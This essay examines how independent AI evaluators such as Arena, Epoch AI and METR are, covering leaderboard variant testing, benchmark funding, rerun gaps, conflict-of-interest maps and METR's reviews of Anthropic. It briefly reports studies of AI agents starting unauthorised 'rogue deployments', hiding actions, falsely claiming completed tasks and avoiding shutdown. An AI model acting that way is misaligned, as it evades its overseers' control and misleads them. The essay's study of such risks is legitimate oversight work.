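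The objection to the simulation is sound, and 11 points is a more credible estimate of the effect of luck alone than 50 or 100. An 11-point advantage still matters near the top of a ranking where a few points separate the leaders. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the leaderboard keeps the old votes. If 3,000 pre-release votes stay in the calculation and 2,000 new ones are added, the advantage falls to about 6.6 points.

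The operators also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That defence works when the favoured variant is better in general, but it is weaker when the variant only suits Arena's visitors, as the training experiment suggests can happen, or when the developer releases a different variant. The operators were right, though, that the training experiment involved no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own questions.

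Both sides are partly right about whether the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, announced in March 2024 that it worked with developers on "preview testing". But the operators promised in their reply to state explicitly in a future policy that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this. They added that any developer could do so, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

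Another dispute is largely about definitions. The operators put open models' share of the leaderboard at 40.9% and said the paper reported 8.8%. The paper's figure is 8.9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Its total is 38.6% with open-weight models included.

### What Arena changed

After the dispute, LMArena began marking a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena had dropped the 10-variant threshold, and if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena marked its score as preliminary until it had "enough" fresh votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.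 Arena removes the model if they differ.

Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' most important request, which was to publish the score of every variant. They also suggested a cap of about three variants at a time, but developers can still test as many as Arena has room for. Arena still gives developers the results privately, along with conversation data. The rules don't require anyone to tell readers how many other variants scored lower than the published one.

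Arena may have made lucky choices more valuable by lowering the number of votes it requires for a stable score. Its 2025 policy generally called for 3,000 votes. The minimum is now 1,000, although Arena usually collects more. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so the operators' estimate of 11 points would become about 19 at the new minimum.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

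In September 2025, Arena launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which sells detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

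Arena released an alignment ranking alongside its October funding. It covers whether models take unrequested actions, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Arena as saying that the world needs a neutral third party for such work and that Arena is taking on that role.

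Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks, which accountants would call a self-interest threat. Clients can't buy the public's votes, so Arena is harder to sway than an auditor who writes the verdict personally. But Arena decides how often each model appears, how many private tests to allow and which new rankings to create, and a large client might care about all of these. The financial reports contain no evidence that clients rank higher. To check, outsiders would need a list of clients and the dates they signed up, so they could see whether a developer's rank on Arena rose more than its scores elsewhere after it became a client.

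### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has a different kind of tie because a developer paid for the test itself. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

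Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission, which Epoch did not yet have. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, on 20 December, and Epoch then disclosed the funding. Epoch did not explain until January 2025, after complaints, who owned the problems and who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known that an AI company was paying for the work, although the contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them.

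Access to the solutions does not prove that OpenAI used them. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the problems for training. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a company could gain without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which was still in development.

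A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only fairly large distortions. If a model is expected to solve about 25% of both the held-out problems and the other 250, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its two scores. The held-out problems might also be harder. Running other developers' models on both groups would show whether they are, since those developers had seen neither set of solutions.

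Epoch apologised for the lack of transparency and promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned a further set of harder problems. The held-out set is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it limits what the sponsor can do.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with the more than 25% that OpenAI had announced in December. The gap is weak evidence for the critics' fears because the released model was not the version OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had allowed more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

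### When outsiders rerun a developer's test

Epoch AI made a cleaner comparison by using one simple test on the same models. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with those the developers had published.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
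| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. An eighth model, Mistral Large, had a published score 2.7 points lower than Epoch's, but that score came from another outside evaluator. Across the seven models in the table, developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. If the errors are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 points lower to 3.1 points higher. The data are consistent with honest reporting or slight exaggeration, and they make widespread inflation of five points or more unlikely. There is no obvious sign that Epoch's tie to OpenAI affected the comparison, since GPT-5's difference is close to the average.

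Different evaluators' scores are harder to reconcile when a model has to use tools. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real software bugs. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's score on it by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

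Technical faults also tend to lower the scores that outside testers measure. These testers often reach open-weight models through hosting companies, and Epoch found that some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Such faults can turn a right answer into a wrong one but seldom do the reverse. A developer running its own model on its own servers avoids most of them, so its score may be both higher and more accurate than an outsider's.

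Random variation can be just as large. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of the same setup on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. Part of the spread came from the AI judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. Anyone who published only the best run would overstate the average by 7.4 points. Developers who publish only their best variant on Arena overstate their results in a similar way.

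To separate these causes, an outsider needs to run the test twice, once with the developer's exact setup and once with a standard one. The gap then splits into two parts:

developer's score − standard rerun = (developer's score − rerun with the developer's setup) + (rerun with the developer's setup − standard rerun).

In an invented example, a developer reports a score of 72%, a rerun with its setup gives 71%, and a rerun with a standard setup gives 62%. The developer's setup accounts for 9 of the 10 points between the reported score and the standard rerun, and the remaining point could be chance. If rival models also gain 9 points from the developer's setup, it gives no unfair advantage. If they gain only 2 points, a chart that compares the developer's 72% with rivals' standard scores is misleading, even though each number is correct.

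Readers can rarely do this, because developers seldom describe their setups. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 sets of results from several organisations, 52% contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The study does not say whose scores were higher, and its threshold makes no allowance for chance, so the figure shows how often scores differed, not whether developers inflated theirs. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers had recorded none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had recorded only 17% of them.

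Outside checks are also scarcest for tests of AI agents, where the setup matters most. Developers were the only source for about 15% of results on these tests, compared with under 1% on safety tests. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 discrepancies in how agent tests are scored and reported, 22 of which affect whether a task counts as a success. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Eight of the 40 gave scores from rerunning the competing models under a common setup, while 22 included at least some competitors' scores copied from other reports.

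Records like these are weak evidence of motive. Reiter (2025), a researcher who blogs about evaluation, describes an outside rerun of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified that scored much lower than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the test, but concedes that the company's changes to the setup could perhaps be justified. A company could choose the same scaffold to flatter its model or to show it at its best. Meta could have tested 27 variants to find a lucky score, to find the version people liked most, or both. Internal messages might reveal the motive. Without them, the most useful evidence would be a dated plan, written before testing, that fixed the setup, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which score to publish.

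## Surveys and maps of the evaluators' community

Test records seldom show evaluators' motives, so some critics have examined the evaluators themselves. They argue that the leading evaluation organisations share funders, former employers, offices and beliefs with the companies they judge. Public records can settle much of the argument about money, jobs and offices. Beliefs are harder to check because the main surveys cover company staff, forecasters and the public but give no separate figures for evaluators.

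### A map of funders and careers

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman published a map that connects the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members to AI companies and to charities linked with effective altruism. Readers can trace the connections to public sources. A simpler version shows only billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman reads it as showing that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among them.

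Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, a non-profit that also evaluates AI systems. Page Hedley, Guidelight's chief executive and a former adviser to OpenAI, has worked for Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker within effective altruism. Hedley also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced some of the best evidence on why people disagree about AI risk, so that evidence also comes from within this network of evaluators and funders.

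Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map and calls it "by no means exhaustive", so it may omit some links and get others wrong. Bak-Coleman also names the Center for Democracy & Technology as an exception to the pattern. The map has no comparison group of evaluators outside the Forum, so it can't show whether the Forum's members have more ties than other people who could do the work.

A link on a map of the community shows that money changed hands or that someone held a job, but not how much the recipient depends on the tie. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives some idea of its own dependence, reporting that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Losing the Anthropic donors would cost Transluce about a third of its income, so it has a reason to care what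 they think, even though Anthropic does not control their gifts. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

Whether a tie could bias an evaluator for or against a developer matters, as well as how large the tie is. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has a shareholder that would benefit from a harsh verdict on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

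Ties between a named person and a particular evaluation are more informative than ties between organisations, because a researcher could compare that person's judgments with those of colleagues who read the same material. A link between a billionaire and a charity doesn't allow that comparison. Bak-Coleman found several ties of the first kind. METR disclosed that one evaluator on its 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

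Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with appearances. The standard in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of appearance but a weaker predictor of leniency, since many donors in AI give money precisely because they think the technology is dangerous.

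The appearance of independence matters because outside evaluators are supposed to supply credibility that developers lack. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Evaluators could lose that advantage if the public came to see them as part of the industry, even if their findings were accurate.

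### The case against METR

Gyges's September 2026 essay, "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?", argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that frontier companies embed outside evaluators such as METR, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor works for the government, while Anthropic could remove METR at any time.

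The essay's best evidence on independence is METR's own disclosure about its staff's social ties and its shared research centre, Constellation. Gyges adds that METR accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens", which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but they make it somewhat dependent on the companies because it would have to raise money or do less testing without them.

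The second point concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from, as well as a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's ban on donations from company employees does not cover this route, since an investor in Anthropic need not work there. Still, influence would have to pass through two grant-makers to reach anyone at METR, and the essay contains no evidence that it did.

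Gyges also argues that METR is too small, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. This is a serious objection to relying on METR as a supervisor, but it concerns capacity. Hiring more people from the same circle would not resolve the question of METR's independence.

METR once described its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison suggests. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. It has since done much larger assessments, and readers now give its conclusions more weight.

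### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

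The movement became a political target in 2026. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That rules out the board seat as a tie during the investigation. It doesn't rule out the hope of a seat, but there is no evidence of that.

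The two accusations imply opposite errors. Evaluators who are too friendly with developers would be expected to understate danger, and those who belong to a movement that fears AI to overstate it. Both accusations could be true, of different people or of one person on different questions, but a critic who makes both needs to say which findings each would explain.

People with common origins have also fallen out. Nolan describes an open break between Anthropic and parts of the safety community before the company's stock market flotation in November 2026. Steven Adler, another co-founder of Guidelight and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A map of careers would show Adler as one more link between an evaluator and the industry but would not show this opinion, and a reader of Guidelight's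 work on Anthropic would want to know about both.

### How shared assumptions could bias a verdict

METR says on its website that AI systems will probably one day do most of what people can do, and that humanity could lose control of them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The two organisations share some assumptions about what matters.

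These assumptions could make an evaluator too trusting. An evaluator who thinks dangerous AI is coming anyway may be glad that one of the leading companies admits the danger, and may give its explanations the benefit of the doubt. The evaluator may also accept the company's list of risks. If both worry most about losing control of AI, they may spend months on that and neglect a more ordinary harm, such as bad medical advice.

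The same assumptions could make an evaluator too alarmed. When an AI agent deletes a log file, an evaluator who expects deception is more likely to conclude that the agent was hiding what it had done.

Developers may sometimes welcome an alarming finding. Curi notes that some methods of AI evaluation grew out of efforts to market new models. A report that a model can do a week of expert work may worry the public but impress customers, so an evaluator who overestimates capability could please the company. Researchers looking for bias therefore need to separate judgments of what a model can do from judgments of whether it is safe.

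### What surveys reveal about beliefs

In August 2026, Anthropic measured how far its staff differ from the public by asking 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. The table combines the survey's figures with those in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026).

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
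|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |

With samples this large, chance could shift the 52-point gap in the first row by only about two points. The bigger uncertainty is who chose to answer. Nolan puts Anthropic's headcount at more than 5,000 by November, so perhaps a quarter of the staff took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

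The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in experience of AI and see little sign that the groups hold different theories of the labour market. Staff have more information about what the newest models can do, but they also work among colleagues who believe in those models, at a company whose success depends on them. The survey cannot separate these influences.

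Evaluators' views might fall anywhere between those of company staff and those of the public. A survey could test this by asking evaluators the same questions and comparing their answers with those of both groups. If the evaluators' answers matched those of Anthropic's staff, this would be the first direct support for the claim of shared beliefs.

### Why disagreement about danger persists

Surveys of danger show a different pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with an expert panel's estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The questions cover different events and periods, so the ratio between the figures means little. But Amodei, who heads an AI developer, is plainly more worried here than the outside experts,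 so an evaluator who absorbed his assumptions would lean towards alarm.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why such gaps last. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how its researchers brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), put it at 0.12%. The two sides discussed their reasons at length and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds.

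Neither side changed its view much. One of the most promising questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had failed to engage or to understand one another. The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer timescales. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also stresses this point. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong, and whether society would have time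 to adapt.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a compatible result by analysing what leading optimists and pessimists had said on a popular podcast. The two groups differed mainly in their forecasts and in their ideas of how AI would cause harm or could be controlled, and less in their moral values. This is mildly encouraging for evaluation, because tests can provide evidence about a forecast more easily than about a moral principle. However, neither the 22 volunteers nor the podcast guests were a sample of evaluators.

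### Which group is right

When groups hold different beliefs about AI, outcomes can show which group is wrong, and some outcomes are now available for capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

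The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had forecast faster progress than most, but he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and they had reached 94% by September.

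Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, and chose which forecasts to score, but the misses are too large for that choice to explain them all. A panel of only detached outsiders would have been less accurate about the speed of progress than one that included company insiders, which is a drawback of requiring distance from the industry.

A person's record of correctly predicting how fast AI improves does not show that they are right about its dangers, such as whether it will deceive its makers. There is no comparable list of settled forecasts of catastrophe, since the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 is consistent with both a 2% and a 25% chance of one in later decades.

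### The evaluators' replies

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies were well suited to judging what models can do. Todd's comparison gives this some support. The shortage of qualified evaluators explains why these ties exist but doesn't remove their effects. The shortage also results partly from how companies share access, because people can't learn to test frontier models without using them.

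METR also replies that it refuses money from companies. This policy removes one of the clearest financial threats to its independence and distinguishes it from evaluators that sell their services to developers. But most of Gyges's and Bak-Coleman's examples concern friendship, future jobs or shared beliefs, which the policy does not address.

Evaluators have also published findings that developers would probably rather not see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR also reported, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that always sided with its friends would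 not have published either finding, but one with a milder bias could have, because an evaluator that makes every verdict a little too generous will still criticise a developer when the evidence is bad enough.

### Mixed teams and structured disagreement

Adding evaluators who share a belief does little to correct it, for the same reason that a panel of similar AI judges is only as informative as a few independent ones. Bayes' rule shows how adding people who disagree could help more.

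Suppose that two evaluators read the same transcript, and both think it five times as likely to come from a model that hides its aims as from one that doesn't. Each multiplies their starting odds by five:

odds after reading = odds before reading × 5.

An evaluator who began with a 1% suspicion of deception ends at about 5%, while one who began at 30% ends at about 68%. Their verdicts look contradictory, although they agree completely about the evidence. If everyone on the team had begun at 30%, the report would present a consensus that the model was probably deceptive, and readers would not learn how much of that conclusion came from the transcript.

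A mixed team could avoid this by having each member write down a starting estimate, and what would change it, before seeing any results. Members would then weigh the evidence separately and publish the factor as well as the verdict. If one said five and another said one, they would disagree about the transcript itself, which a further test might resolve. If they agreed on five, readers could apply it to their own starting estimates.

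Some people are willing to work this way. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which asks companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements, was signed by people with very different views of AI. They include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They agree on the conditions for a credible evaluation, which is easier than agreeing on its conclusions.

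The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that members of mixed teams will rarely come to agree, so the teams would be useful mostly for showing readers where their members disagree. The teams would also need enough sceptics with the skill to test frontier models. Elon Musk has suggested that developers review each other's models, which would supply the skill, but a rival gains from a harsh verdict and from any secrets it learns. Whoever picks the team can also bias its findings. A developer could satisfy a rule about differing viewpoints by inviting people who have always thought the danger was imaginary.

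## What METR's published assessments show

Career histories can show that an evaluator has ties to a developer, but the evaluator's reports are a better place to look for the effects of those ties. METR's reports are useful here because METR assessed Anthropic several times between October 2025 and November 2026 and described how it did the work. These assessments have no comparison group, so they can show how a tie affected the work in one instance but not how large such effects usually are.

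### Who pays METR

Donations provide most of METR's income. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large grant. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The AI Security Institute and the European AI Office are public bodies, which have no stake in a favourable verdict on a particular company.

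METR uses free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a company stopped supplying them, METR's other work would also cost more.

METR has committed to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Its test is how a reasonable outsider would react, which covers friendships and hoped-for jobs that METR's ban on donations from company employees does not. But people at METR apply the test, and they may know that a colleague is conscientious when a stranger would not, so they could easily underestimate how much the stranger would worry.

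### The first review of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that Anthropic had overstated what its alignment tests could rule out.

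Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft in August, along with a critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers. It also let the team ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the model.

One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator who had accepted the first answer would have missed this.

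METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one employee in ten knew of a discrepancy, an interview with one employee chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, while ten such interviews would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

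Anthropic made small cuts to the public version of its report and marked where they were. METR judged the cuts justified on balance after considering their extent, Anthropic's reasons for them, the public's interest in the information and whether any cut affected METR's own conclusions. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and made no changes.

The review has no separate conflict-of-interest statement, but it discloses that a few METR staff gave informal feedback on earlier drafts of Anthropic's report. If any of them later worked on the review, they were partly judging a text they had helped improve, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

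METR's own list of criticisms also changed, from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the review to 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the published version. According to METR, Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, and some issues on the final list were new. A review ought to work this way, but someone who has only the final list can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a missing issue or METR was persuaded to drop it.

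### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR handled this problem better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It told readers to rely on its review of the February version because that was the version it first received.

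The evaluators again had the unredacted text, and METR (2026) judged the redactions by the same four criteria as before. They accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although they found several of the supporting claims weak. They also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

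METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research, which covers the risk that a model able to do research by itself could lead to a catastrophe. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research on how badly people judge their own use of AI was another reason to doubt the survey.

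METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions this time, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. METR had obtained some of this material through other projects with Anthropic. It did not examine whether the company was right to leave the material out. A report that only summarises private data may look complete, because it has no marked redactions to show readers that something is missing.

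In both reviews, METR agreed partly because the weeks after the model's release had been uneventful. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but METR could not have used it to advise on whether to release the model. The May review is also easy to misrepresent, because a company could truthfully announce that METR agreed the risk was very low and omit that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

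### Four companies and a silent exit

In late 2025 METR (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies regularly, instead of one model at a time. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI.

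METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected that within months, rogue deployments could plausibly be substantially more robust.

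The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could remove or anonymise its own private information. METR noted a cut only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some supporting details without any note in the report.

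Each company could also leave the pilot without an announcement until it approved the release of its private information. By then, it could have read METR's private report on its own results. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole. For example, if 40 out of 100 companies received alarming private reports and half of those 40 then withdrew, 20 of the remaining 80 would have alarming reports. Readers would see a rate of 25% instead of 40%.

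The option to withdraw quietly matters even if no company uses it, because METR knew while negotiating over what it could disclose that a company might withdraw if pressed too hard. In METR's defence, some companies might have refused to join the pilot without that option, and the public would then have learned less. If companies still agreed to take part, naming every company that started and saying which ones withdrew would remove most of the distortion.

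### What METR left out to preserve relationships

METR explains the silent exit by saying that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It admits that this dependence also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim.

METR says that the omitted claims were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Many careful authors would cut such claims regardless of whom they embarrassed, but the omissions were biased if METR would have kept equally weak and marginal claims that made the company look good. If a draft contains 20 flattering and 20 unflattering claims, all equally well supported, and the evaluator cuts 10 of the unflattering ones and nothing else, readers get twice as much praise as criticism,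 even if every remaining sentence is accurate. METR does not give such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether its omissions were that lopsided or affected only a few sentences.

Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback. If customers or regulators learn that one company monitors its agents less carefully than its rivals, they can put pressure on that company. An industry-wide verdict spares each company that pressure, although comparisons could mislead readers if the companies had supplied different amounts of information.

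The dependence METR describes comes mostly from needing companies' cooperation, not from who pays its salaries. Even a donor-funded evaluator has a reason to avoid offending a company whose cooperation it needs, and METR hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR stands by its conclusions despite these constraints. Given its admission, relationships probably changed what the report contains, but it is unclear whether they changed the main verdict.

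### The November assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, its closest look at a single company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

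METR's access was broad but limited. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received the chance to try unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

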